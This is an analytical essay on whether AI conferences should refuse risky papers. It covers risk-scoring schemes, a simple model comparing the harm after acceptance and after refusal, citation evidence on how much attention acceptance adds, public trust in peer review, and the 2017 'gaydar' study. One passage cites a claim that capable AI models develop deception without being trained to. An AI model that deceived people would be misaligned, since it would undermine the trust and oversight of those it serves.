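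People can also decide together. After two studies in the early 2000s that some thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen for such papers and seek outside advice. Bostrom and colleagues think this "may have helped lift the curse". AI conferences could do the same, and the NeurIPS experiment suggests what they might gain by comparing reviews. Its organisers accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, which let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. But they rejected four that one committee had accepted, because they thought each had a fatal flaw. The Montreal institute suggests that authors disclose where they have submitted a paper before and why it was rejected. Authors could still post a preprint, so a pact among conferences would limit endorsement more than access.

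Such a pact could also block too much research. Bostrom and colleagues show that the same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can block a decision, as permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can. If every conference honoured the others' refusals, the most cautious committee would decide for the whole field, and a biased one could keep an author out of all of them. A majority vote would follow the middle opinion instead of the most permissive or most cautious one.

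Some people doubt that acting alone is usually a mistake. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online forum post, replies to Bostrom and colleagues, who had already raised the example of Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answer their own example by suggesting that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They add that scientists now win prizes for originality and probably need less encouragement to defy the group than they did before the Enlightenment.

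AI researchers seem more willing to accept common rules than to agree on what those rules should be. In an unscientific survey of 20 researchers after the 2019 dinner, Leibowicz and colleagues found them split between near-total openness, review before publication, and sharing within trusted groups. But there was a consensus that any restrictions should be standard across the field rather than designed separately by each organisation.

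## How the two outcomes can be compared

A rule for the whole field would need a way to identify the papers it restricts. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute sketched one in 2020, modelled on how cybersecurity teams rank threats. A venue would list the specific risks that an AI model could pose and weight each by how bad its consequences might be. Each reviewer would pick the risks relevant to the paper and score each from 0 to 5 for likelihood. The venue would multiply each score by its weight, add the results to get each reviewer's total, and average the totals. If the average was above a preset number, the venue could reject the paper immediately, send it to outside experts, or publish it under much stricter requirements.

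In an invented example, three reviewers read a paper on cloning voices. Fraud has a weight of 8 and harassment a weight of 5. One reviewer scores fraud 4 and harassment 2, for a weighted total of 42. Another gives both a 2, for a total of 26. The third thinks only fraud is relevant and scores it 2, for a total of 16. The average is 28, so the paper passes if the highest total allowed is 30.

But the reviewer whose score was 42 may be the only one of the three who knows anything about fraud. The institute admits that its scheme could rate a dangerous paper as low risk, and it relies mostly on recruiting reviewers from varied backgrounds to prevent this. Averaging the scores makes that variety less useful, because it dilutes the score of the one reviewer who sees a risk the others miss.

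Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, avoid a similar dilution in their scheme for research on AI systems that deceive people. They score a project from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, such as the severity and reversibility of the possible harm, and the highest score alone decides which safeguards apply. One study they assess scores 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2, so it needs the safeguards for level 3 even though its average is 2. A conference could likewise act on the judgment of its most worried reviewer, but it would then have to deal with many more false alarms.

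### What a danger score leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate score would describe only the paper. The value of refusing a paper is the difference between what would happen if the editor refused it and what would happen if the editor accepted it. That difference may be tiny for an alarming paper whose code has been online for a year, and larger for a mildly worrying paper whose authors would abandon it after a rejection. The Montreal scheme would score the alarming paper higher, and it has no step for estimating what refusal would change.

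Other procedures have the same gap. Starace and colleagues argue that restricting research on deception would not prevent deception in AI, because capable models develop it without being trained to, but none of their five dimensions reflects this. NeurIPS asks its 2026 ethics reviewers about the "risks and harms of the work" and how authors could reduce them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a form for withholding material, but the form has no entry for the chance that the material will become public anyway.

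For the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, a large computer security conference, the organisers required authors to give separate justifications for doing the research and for publishing it, and encouraged them to defend any assumptions about how likely different outcomes were. They also pointed out in the guidelines that adversaries may discover a vulnerability independently. But these instructions concern the authors' choice between publishing and keeping quiet. The review committee has less control over whether the work becomes public, because authors are allowed to post a preprint during the review, so the work may already be public when the committee rejects it.

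### A simple model

A little algebra makes the comparison explicit. Suppose that a paper would have a reach of *R* readers if its authors just put it online. Acceptance multiplies this by *k*. If the venue refuses the paper, there is a probability *q* that it becomes public anyway, without the endorsement. The average reader causes an amount of harm *m*, by misusing the result or by acting on a false one. (Most readers cause none, so *m* may be very small.) Critics and defenders prevent some of this harm, and *d* is the amount they prevent per reader. It needs two values, *d*ₐ after acceptance and *d*ᵣ after refusal, because a paper in a good venue may attract more critics, or fewer. The expected net harm is then:

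- after acceptance, *kR*(*m* − *d*ₐ)
- after refusal, *qR*(*m* − *d*ᵣ)

With the illustrative values *R* = 1, *k* = 2, *q* = 0.7, *m* = 1 and *d*ᵣ = 0.1, refusal leads to an expected harm of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and acceptance to 2 × (1 − *d*ₐ). Acceptance is better only if *d*ₐ is greater than 0.685, which means critics and defenders would have to prevent more than two-thirds of the harm from an accepted paper, compared with a tenth of the harm from a refused one that surfaced.

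That condition is hard to meet, but it depends heavily on *k* and *q*. Citation studies can help to estimate *k*, and the evidence for *q* is what happened to papers that venues rejected. The table gives the value that *d*ₐ must exceed for other combinations of *k* and *q*, with *m* = 1 and *d*ᵣ = 0.1.

| | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.7 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1.2 | 0.925 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| *k* = 2 | 0.955 | 0.685 | 0.55 |
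| *k* = 5 | 0.982 | 0.874 | 0.82 |

If a preprint is already online and acceptance would increase its reach by only a fifth, a modest improvement in the criticism it receives is enough to justify acceptance. If rejection nearly always keeps a paper from circulating, almost no amount of criticism could make up for publishing it. Two people who agree on how dangerous a paper is can therefore disagree about whether to accept it, if one expects rejection to stop it from circulating and the other expects it to circulate anyway.

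Acceptance is better when *k*(*m* − *d*ₐ) is less than *q*(*m* − *d*ᵣ), so the paper's danger, *R*, doesn't affect which outcome is better. If critics and defenders prevent a fixed share of the harm, whatever its size, *m* cancels too. The better choice is the same for a paper ten times as harmful, though ten times as much is at stake. On this simple model, a high danger score is a good reason to take more care over the decision, for example by calling in outside experts as the Montreal institute suggests, but it isn't on its own a reason to reject the paper.

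Real cases are more complicated, because a startling result is probably more likely to become public even if a venue rejects it, and also more likely to attract critics.

The multiplier *k* reflects both the extra readers a paper gains from acceptance and the extra trust each reader places in it. If an accepted paper has 1.6 times as many readers, and each is 1.25 times as likely to act on it, then *k* is 2. The extra trust matters most when the results are unsound. Acceptance may also change *d*ₐ, which falls if endorsement discourages scrutiny, as the Montreal institute thinks, and rises if a famous venue attracts critics.

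Withholding a result can also lower *d*. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases because there was no treatment. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that this also severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins. Secrecy kept the sequence from possible misusers but also delayed the discovery that the alarm was at least partly mistaken.

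In the model, any refused paper that becomes public does so without a venue's endorsement. This is a simplification, because some refused papers will get into another conference of equal standing. For those papers, refusal does little more than delay publication.

### When one reader is enough

Adding up the harm from each reader works for unsound results, but not for a method of causing a single catastrophe. In that case, the comparison should use the chance that at least one reader succeeds.

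If *n* readers can use the result, and each independently has a probability *p* of doing the harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same formula to well-meaning people who might release a dangerous discovery.

If five highly skilled and determined misusers read the preprint, each with a 50% chance of success (*p* = 0.5), the chance of harm is about 0.97. If acceptance doubles their number to ten, it rises to 0.999. If the readers are instead 100 amateurs, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of harm is about 0.63, and doubling their number to 200 raises it to about 0.87.

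Endorsement therefore matters little when the misusers are skilled. Harm is almost certain once a handful of them have the paper, so refusing to endorse a public preprint removes only about 3% of the risk. Even that figure is probably too high, since acceptance is unlikely to double the number of skilled misusers who find the paper. A refusal would protect people only if it kept the result from all of these misusers. When the misusers are amateurs, refusal removes about a quarter of the risk even if the preprint stays online. If *p* is so small that harm is unlikely either way, doubling the number of readers roughly doubles the risk, much as in the simpler model.

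Defences lower *p*, each misuser's chance of success. What defenders learn from the accepted paper would have to halve that chance to cancel out the doubling from 100 to 200 amateurs. Against ten skilled misusers, defenders would have to cut *p* from 0.5 to below 0.07 to make the harm less likely than not. But the formula probably overstates the effect of extra readers, because misusers' failures are not independent. If they all lack the same piece of equipment, 200 misusers are not much worse than 100.

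Full secrecy helps against skilled misusers only if they could not have found the result themselves. Lewis and colleagues argue that where the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, researchers can share easily discovered hazards widely, because those people probably know them already. Lewis and colleagues consider it riskier to publicise the same hazards to many unsophisticated people, because many of them would never have discovered the hazards alone. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can apply a result but not discover it, and who gain the most from publication. If two of the five skilled misusers would have made the discovery anyway, perfect secrecy lowers the chance of harm from 0.97 to 0.75, so harm remains likely.

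Results are also hard to keep secret, and peer review increases the number of people who could disclose them. If ten authors, reviewers and organisers know of a result, and each has a 5% chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The article *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that each citation of a public hazard makes the details easier to find. This added risk from acceptance would come mainly from amateurs.

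### An objection to counting what others would do

Shevlane and Dafoe would have an editor count only part of *q*. They accept that publication matters less if attackers would discover the result themselves or learn it from one another. But they would exclude the possibility that other researchers will publish it, and have the editor ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Otherwise, every conference could justify publishing a risky result on the grounds that another conference would publish it anyway.

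Assuming that all venues and authors follow the same rule can change the answer. If such a rule brought *q* down from 0.7 to 0.2, the value of *d*ₐ needed to justify acceptance in the original example would rise from 0.685 to 0.91. This assumption makes sense for conferences that are writing a common policy. It is less convincing for an editor deciding about one paper when no such policy exists and the preprint is already public. If the editor rejects the paper as though everyone else would too, the preprint stays online and may receive less useful criticism.

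### The ordinary benefits of research

So far the model has included only one benefit of research, which is helping people prevent harm. Shevlane and Dafoe limit their framework in the same way and warn against deciding what to publish on that basis alone. They list economic growth, scientific progress and greater civilian control of science among the benefits they leave out. Because of such benefits, a paper could be worth publishing even if it helps attackers more than defenders.

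If each reader brings an ordinary benefit *b*, the net harm becomes *kR*(*m* − *d*ₐ − *b*) after acceptance and *qR*(*m* − *d*ᵣ − *b*) after refusal. With *b* at 0.3 in the original example, the value that *d*ₐ must exceed falls from 0.685 to 0.49. If the benefits outweigh the remaining harm, the extra readers that acceptance brings count in its favour.

Danger scores regain some importance when the benefits are included. If a paper were ten times as harmful but no more useful, critics and defenders would have to prevent about 67% of its harm to justify acceptance, instead of 49%. The Montreal scheme is right to count danger against a paper, but deciding how much danger is too much also requires estimates of the benefits and of what refusal would achieve. The extended model still treats one paper at a time, so it leaves out any effect that refusals have on what researchers work on next.

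### Where the views divide

Some people value openness for its own sake and would oppose restrictions whatever the value of *q*. Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most disagreements about publication instead come from more specific beliefs, which they group into beliefs about risks, about whether restrictions work, and about how soon much more dangerous AI will arrive. For reputable venues in particular, the dispute turns mainly on four factual questions:

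1. How much reach does acceptance add? The case for refusal needs the increase to be large among people who would do harm, and not just among academics who cite the paper.
2. How much trust does acceptance add? If readers believe accepted papers more readily and check them less, endorsement makes unsound results worse. If it draws in competent critics, it may do the opposite.
3. What happens to refused work? It may vanish, remain online as a preprint or appear in another venue, and refusal prevents much more harm if it vanishes.
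4. Who uses the result? A few experts, a large number of amateurs and a company that trusts a false claim call for different decisions, and so does a result that defenders can act on before anyone misuses it.

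## How much attention acceptance adds

Researchers usually measure a paper's reach by counting the later papers that cite it, because nobody can count all its readers. Papers that ICLR accepted as posters, its ordinary form of acceptance, have a median of 12 citations, compared with 1 for rejected papers, according to *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis*, a tally on a personal website. The averages are about 122 and 24. If acceptance caused the whole difference, it would multiply a paper's academic reach by at least five.

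Acceptance almost certainly doesn't explain the whole citation gap between accepted and rejected papers, because conferences try to accept the better papers and partly succeed. In a simulation of ICLR 2027, *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) puts the median accepted paper at the 75th percentile of quality and the median rejected paper at the 38th. The better papers would probably attract more citations even if ICLR kept its decisions secret.

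Rejected papers give some idea of how large this effect could be, since ICLR's endorsement can't explain differences in their citations. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, compared rejected papers whose scores came within half a point of the typical accepted paper's with lower-scoring rejected papers. The first group had a median of about 9 citations and the second about 5. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 rejected ICLR submissions and found that those with the highest average scores later received more citations than a random selection would have. Some of the stronger papers probably got into other conferences later, which would have increased their citations.

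Attention can also come before acceptance. An area chair who has seen a preprint from a famous laboratory may favor the submission. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, found signs of this at ICLR. Among borderline papers with the same scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution had a lower acceptance rate, by 3.4 percentage points when a preprint made the authors identifiable and by only 0.2 points when it did not. A famous name probably brings citations as well, so the authors' reputation may explain both the acceptance and the readership of some papers.

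### The same work in different venues

One way to remove differences in quality is to compare copies of the same paper published in different journals. In *The impact factor's Matthew effect*, Larivière and Gingras (2009) searched a large database for such duplicates, which they identified by matching title, first author and number of references. They found 4,532 pairs in journals with different impact factors. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in a year. The "Matthew effect" is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of recognition to go to those who already have it.

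The copy in the journal with the higher impact factor averaged 11.9 citations, and the other copy averaged 6.33. The medians were closer, at 2.74 and 1.60. In 44% of the pairs the copy in the higher-impact journal had more citations, in 22% the other copy did, and the rest were tied, mostly because neither copy had been cited. The gap was almost threefold in physics and in engineering, but there was no gap among the 74 pairs in mathematics.

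This is good evidence that a journal's standing affects citations, but it probably overstates the effect on how many people a paper reaches. A researcher who knows the result needs to cite only one of the two copies, and may choose the one in the better-known journal. Some of these researchers would presumably have cited the obscure copy if it had been the only one, so part of the twofold gap may reflect which copy people chose to cite rather than how many found the result.

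The typical pair also appeared in two modest journals, with average impact factors of 1.11 and 0.47. The gap between *Nature* and a preprint could be much larger. All the papers predate 2010, so the study is weak evidence about a field in which readers often see the preprint first.

Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, made a similar comparison within natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Researchers in this branch can send a paper to a general machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS or ICLR, or to the specialist venues associated with the Association for Computational Linguistics. Identical papers rarely appear in both, so Jurgens used software to match each language paper at a general conference with the three specialist papers from the same year that had the most similar titles and abstracts. The papers at general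 conferences had about 75% more citations than their matches.

Jurgens then checked whether more famous authors explained the gap. For 4,015 authors who had published in both kinds of venue, he compared each author's papers at general conferences with the same author's most similar specialist papers. The gap grew to 118%, so fame alone is unlikely to explain it.

But authors may send their best work to the general conferences, and they seem to know which of their papers are best. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers with several submissions to ICML 2023 to rank them just after the deadline, before reviews had come in. The papers they ranked first later received twice as many citations as those they ranked last. That is about the size of the gap Jurgens found between papers by the same author. If people save their stronger papers for NeurIPS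 and ICLR, that choice could account for much of his 118%.

Jurgens says he is not claiming that moving a paper to a general conference would raise its citations. His group of specialist venues also includes workshops and a second-tier outlet called Findings, so part of the citation gap may be due to differences in selectivity.

A more basic limit is that Jurgens measured only what authors might gain by choosing one good venue over another, since the leading language conferences are reputable venues themselves. An editor who refuses a dangerous paper may leave it with no venue at all. The loss of attention could then be greater than his figures suggest, although the flaws in the comparison tend to make those figures too high.

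### Accepted papers against rejected ones

Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *An Open Review of OpenReview*, compared the citation rates of accepted and rejected papers among 2,560 submissions to ICLR 2020. They divided each paper's citations by the number of days it had been online, so that older preprints would not have an advantage. The citation rates of the two groups differed sharply.

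Tran and colleagues concluded that high-scoring papers had more citations mainly because ICLR had accepted them, which gave them exposure at the conference. Across all submissions, the correlation between a paper's rank by reviewers' scores and its rank by citation rate was 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. It was only 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected and withdrawn papers. If better papers simply attracted more citations, scores should also predict citations within each group, but they barely did.

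The argument is weaker than it looks. Acceptance depends heavily on scores, so the accepted and rejected groups each have a much narrower range of scores than the full set of papers. Correlations usually shrink when the range narrows, and this one could have fallen substantially even if acceptance had no effect on citations. Area chairs may also notice strengths that the scores don't reflect. Tran and colleagues found a real gap, but they did not hold quality constant, so their results don't show how much of it acceptance at ICLR caused.

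Su and colleagues offer a slightly better comparison, between some authors' favourite accepted papers and other authors' favourite rejected ones. The table gives the average number of citations each group received in the 16 months from July 2023.

| | Accepted by ICML | Rejected or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first by the author | 27.4 | 12.4 |
| Ranked last by the author | 13.8 | 6.4 |

In both rows, the accepted papers had about 2.2 times as many citations as the rejected ones. The rejected papers that authors liked most had nearly as many citations as the accepted papers that authors liked least.

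The two columns contain different people, however. An author needed at least two accepted papers to count in the first column and at least two rejected papers to count in the second, so the first column probably has the stronger researchers, which would inflate the gap. Some of the rejected papers must have been accepted elsewhere during those 16 months, which would shrink it. It is hard to tell which error is larger, so 2.2 is a rough guess at the effect of acceptance, and the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

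### Rejected papers that became famous

Some papers are exceptions to these averages. Cortes and Lawrence, the program chairs of NeurIPS 2014, looked up the citations of that year's submissions seven years later (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the 414 accepted ones.

Reviewers' scores did not predict which of the accepted papers would become influential. The correlation was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

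Other records also include rejected papers that were widely cited. *ReviewGuard* (2026) lists papers that conferences first rejected, including MMBench, with 1,618 citations, and CogVLM, with 697. ICML had rejected seven of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations in Su and colleagues' data. The tally on the personal website includes a paper rejected by ICLR that has 19,629 citations, more than twice as many as any paper ICLR had selected as a "spotlight".

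Rejected papers can still become famous. But these examples don't show that acceptance adds no attention, because the same papers might have had even more readers if the conference had accepted them. Many of them may also have had another venue's backing, since much of the work that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in respected venues.

The exceptions still matter because alarming results are probably the least likely to stay obscure after a rejection, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's own examples suggested. If so, average figures overstate how much attention an alarming paper would lose if a venue rejected it.

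### The search for near misses

A better test would compare papers that were barely accepted with papers that were barely rejected. Economists often use this method when an exam or election has a sharp cut-off, because people just above and just below it are nearly the same. But AI conferences have no such cut-off. At ICLR, an area chair can accept one paper with middling scores and reject another with the same scores.

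In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied researchers who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They tried using a threshold at ICLR, but crossing it did not produce a clear enough jump in acceptance. They instead compared accepted and rejected researchers, giving more weight to the rejected ones who most resembled the accepted ones in their reviews, age, education and job history. Among those not already working at one of six large technology firms, acceptance raised the chance of joining one by about 3 percentage points in the first year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers.

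The match was not perfect, since the accepted papers still had average ratings 0.38 points higher. Miserocchi and colleagues use citations to compare researchers who moved to the large firms with those who took tenure-track university jobs, but they do not report whether acceptance by ICLR brought a paper more citations than rejection would have.

Their job results still suggest that acceptance attracts attention from companies as well as academics, and companies could build a paper's result into a product. They also support the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's view that refusal harms a researcher's career. But an employer may hire a researcher with an accepted paper without ever reading it, so the job results are better evidence about the value of the credential than about the spread of the method.

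Ibrahim and colleagues come closer to the needed comparison. They collected 10,416 borderline ICLR papers, of which the conference had accepted 4,922 and rejected 5,494, and looked for citations to both sets. But they were studying whether area chairs treated different groups of authors fairly, so they compared authors from prestigious institutions with other authors, first among the accepted papers and then among the rejected ones. They did not report the citation gap between accepted and rejected papers. Someone could probably calculate it from the same data, but comparing simple averages would not be enough, because the chance of acceptance ranged from 12% at the bottom of their borderline group to 86% at the top.

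NeurIPS has twice come close, unintentionally, to running the ideal experiment on how much attention acceptance adds. In 2014, and again in 2021, it had two committees review some of the same papers. The 2014 committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. If the organisers had chosen at random which of those 43 to accept, they would have had accepted and rejected groups of similar quality. Instead they accepted all 43, which left no rejected group to compare. Even with random selection, a few very popular papers could have skewed the result in such a small sample.

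### Attention without a venue

Well-known authors can attract readers without a journal or conference. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The manuscripts drew worldwide notice because of the company's name and the results, without a journal's endorsement. Readers also learned of problems with them without waiting for a referee. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company had taken down three of the manuscripts over a sign error.

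An unknown mathematician who posted the same proofs could not have counted on that reception. There is some evidence that who wrote an ordinary AI paper also affects how much attention it gets. Among borderline papers with equal scores, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those from prestigious institutions had more citations, whether or not ICLR had accepted them. They point out that greater visibility would produce this pattern even if the papers were equally good. Miserocchi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Färber and Tampakis, which found that AI research with industry co-authors gets more attention online.

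Acceptance probably adds most to the reach of unknown researchers. A conference that refused dangerous papers would therefore do more to keep an unknown student's result obscure than to restrain a large company, even though the company is more likely to have the money and computers to produce a powerful new method.

### What citations leave out

Citations are a poor measure of the readers who matter most here. A forger who copies a voice-cloning method does not cite the paper, and neither does a police force that buys unreliable software. Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations do not capture use by industry, influence on public policy or public awareness. None of the comparisons above counts news stories or social-media posts, so they do not test the claim that journalists follow reputable venues.

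Citations show some movement between fields. Huang found that 20.6% of the papers citing a sample of ICLR work within three years were outside core AI, in areas such as healthcare and biology. The sample leaned towards influential papers, so the share for ordinary ones may differ. Citations also capture only readers who write research papers themselves.

A refutation adds to a paper's citation count just as much as a study that builds on its result. In terms of the earlier model, a rise in citations could therefore mean more readers who might do harm, or more of the scrutiny that prevents it.

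Timing is also a problem, because a misuser may act within days, while citations take months to appear and databases take longer to record them. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports two counts of first-year citations for 123 papers. The early count suggested that 57% had none, but a later count, made once the database had caught up, reduced the share to 8%. A study that compares accepted and rejected papers too soon could miss a real difference between them.

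Researchers also cannot find citations for rejected papers that never appeared anywhere, so most of these comparisons cover only the rejected papers that did appear. They therefore understate how much rejection reduces a paper's reach. This matters less for the model, because *q* already covers the chance that a rejected paper never appears.

The studies suggest that acceptance might roughly double a paper's academic readership, but they don't cover risky papers separately, and conferences have refused too few papers as dangerous to make a useful sample. Readership among misusers could grow much less if skilled ones already search the preprints, or more than double if amateurs learn about methods only from the coverage of big conferences. The difference is large enough to change a decision. According to the earlier table, if a preprint is certain to stay online and acceptance doubles its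 harmful readership, critics must prevent more than 55% of the harm for acceptance to do less harm than rejection. If acceptance adds only a fifth to that readership, they must prevent more than 25%.

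## Whether readers trust peer-reviewed work more and question it less

Extra readers do more harm if they also believe what they read. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute assumed that people question a paper less once they know it has passed peer review. This may be true of many journalists, but experiments suggest that the public hardly notices the difference between peer-reviewed papers and unreviewed ones.

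### The public

In *Caution, Preprint!*, Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022) asked non-scientists in Germany and the United States to rate, from 1 to 7, the credibility of five research findings published in *Nature* or *Science*. They told some participants that the findings came from peer-reviewed journal articles and others that they came from preprints. In some of the studies, they also explained what peer review is.

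| Participants | Explanation of peer review | Average rating as journal articles | Average rating as preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 in Germany | None | 4.24 | 4.09 |
| 466 in the US | None | 4.73 | 4.58 |
| 113 in Germany | Long | 4.15 | 3.67 |
| 727 in the US | Short | 4.65 | 4.31 to 4.39 |

When participants got no explanation, the gap in trust between preprints and journal articles was small enough to be due to chance, and the larger of those two studies was precise enough to rule out anything but a small effect. Participants who got an explanation trusted preprints less than journal articles. Trust in journal articles was about the same with or without the explanation, so the explanation seems to have lowered trust in preprints without raising trust in reviewed work. This evidence is only suggestive, however, because it compares different groups of people.

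The longer explanation called peer review the "gold standard", which strongly hinted at the expected answer. When another 52 Germans read it and compared the two kinds of publication directly, they rated journal articles at 5.63 and preprints at 4.00. But when Wingen and colleagues checked 200 real preprints in psychology and social science, only 15.5% mentioned that they had not been peer reviewed, and none explained that peer review is a check on quality.

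Many people don't know what a preprint is. In *Public understanding of preprints*, Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) collected 1,702 definitions, about half from American students and the rest from the general public. They counted a definition as accurate if it mentioned any one of three features, such as the lack of peer review. By that generous standard, 27.8% of the students and 9.7% of the public were right. Counting vaguer answers about preliminary results raises the overall share to about 30% and the public's to 16.7%. Some participants had just read a news story that defined the term, which improved the students' definitions but not the public's.

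Disclosing in a news report that a paper is unreviewed may not make readers more sceptical either. In *Using Preprint Sources in Science News* (2025), Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues had American adults read a report about COVID-19 research that was called either a "preprint" or simply a "study". The label had no overall effect on how credible they found the report or the scientists. Among people who noticed the label, it raised credibility, perhaps because they took it as a sign of honesty. Among Republicans, any impression that the science was uncertain lowered credibility. In an earlier experiment, described in the University of Georgia's *What is a preprint*, readers thought findings less certain when the story used tentative wording, but not when it said the research was an unreviewed preprint.

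If lay readers do not see the difference between peer-reviewed and unreviewed work, they will also believe rejected papers that reach the news. Rejection would then protect them mainly by keeping a paper out of the news, and acceptance would do harm mainly by adding readers, since it would raise each reader's trust only a little. Because these labels are weak, the science blogger hildabast concludes that journalists must vet a preprint before they report on it.

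These experiments have two important gaps. Participants read about unnamed journals, so the name *Nature* might still impress them. Nobody told them that a journal had rejected a paper either, and knowing that might put readers off more than the word "preprint" does. But authors have little reason to advertise a rejection, so a rejected preprint usually looks like any other.

A venue's endorsement may also influence lay readers indirectly. In *Starstruck by journal prestige and citation counts?*, Eika and Sandnes (2022) asked 148 students, most of them undergraduates, which details of a reference made them trust it. Citation counts and recent dates mattered most, and whether the work had appeared in a journal or at a conference mattered less. Accepted papers tend to be cited more, so acceptance could make a paper look more trustworthy to students who have never heard of the venue.

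### Researchers and journalists

Many researchers say they look for things other than peer review when judging a preprint. *Credibility of preprints* (Soderberg, Errington and Nosek, 2020) reports a spring 2019 survey that asked 3,759 researchers how important 19 pieces of information would be for judging one. A majority rated eight of them very or extremely important. Seven of these concerned openness, such as links to the data, or independent checks of the authors' claims, and the eighth concerned conflicts of interest. Respondents cared less about the authors' institutions and previous work, and most gave little weight to anonymous comments or simple endorsements.

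This suggests that an unsound preprint would meet some resistance from researchers, and that a venue's approval is not the only thing they trust. But the respondents were describing how they judge preprints, and they might be less careful with papers published in a journal. Soderberg and colleagues cite an earlier international survey in which researchers rated peer review as the most important sign of trustworthy work. People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. For example, a researcher with 50 papers to read may value open data in principle but never look at it.

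AI researchers were probably a small minority of the survey's sample, since social and life scientists made up 59% of it. Researchers who used or liked preprints less put more weight on whether the authors had submitted the paper to a journal. AI researchers read preprints constantly, so they may rely on a venue's approval less than most scientists do, though the survey's correlations were weak.

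Journalists have traditionally given peer review more weight than either group. *Making science public*, a review of how reporters use openly available research, says many science journalists assume that peer review guarantees quality. It also notes that professional organisations have discouraged reporters from using unreviewed work, particularly on controversial subjects. Much of that evidence predates the pandemic, when reporting on preprints surged, according to Fleerackers and colleagues. Disclosing that a study was a preprint then became accepted practice, although outlets still vary widely in how they cover preprints, according to The Journalist's Resource.

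Peer review may affect the public mostly through journalists. A reporter who trusts a journal is more likely to cover its paper, and readers then believe the story without thinking about peer review. This supports the Montreal institute's worry about reach more than its worry about endorsement. It also means that refusing to publish a paper has become a weaker safeguard as reporters have grown used to preprints.

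### The "gaydar" study

In the Montreal institute's main example, we can see how all three groups reacted to one accepted paper. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) used existing face-recognition software to convert photographs from an American dating site into numbers, then looked for patterns that separated gay from straight people. According to KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*, they used 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people, all white.

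Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, the program identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 71% for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. With five pictures of each person, the program's accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women.

The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had accepted the paper before the press noticed it, and the first page of the draft that the researchers posted online mentioned the peer review. *The Economist* reported the study first, according to Kuang (2017), *Can A.I. Be Taught to Explain Itself*. The magazine's issue was dated 9 September 2017, but the article must have been online by 7 September, when the *Guardian* published Levin (2017), *New AI can guess whether gay or straight from photograph*. The printed version of the paper is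 dated 1 February 2018, almost five months later.

On 8 September the advocacy groups GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign called the study "junk science". Their statement, reprinted in Towle's (2017) *GLAAD and HRC Denounce Study*, wrongly said that the study "has not been peer reviewed". The Outline's *That study on artificially intelligent “gaydar” is now under ethical review* made the opposite mistake, reporting that the paper had already come out in the journal. The groups presumably mentioned peer review because they thought its absence would discredit the study. They also accused Stanford of lending the research "its name and credibility", so the university's endorsement also worried them.

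### What the critics showed

The headlines made the software sound far more accurate than it was. *The invention of AI ‘gaydar’* (Vincent, 2017) points to a more realistic test in the paper, with 1,000 men of whom 70 were gay. Of the 100 men the program ranked as most likely to be gay, 47 were gay and 53 were straight. *Author Note* (Kosinski and Wang, 2022) points out that even a perfect program would have included 30 straight men. Nine of the program's top ten were gay. A government using the program to persecute people would therefore accuse many straight men, but it would also find gay men much faster than by picking men at random.

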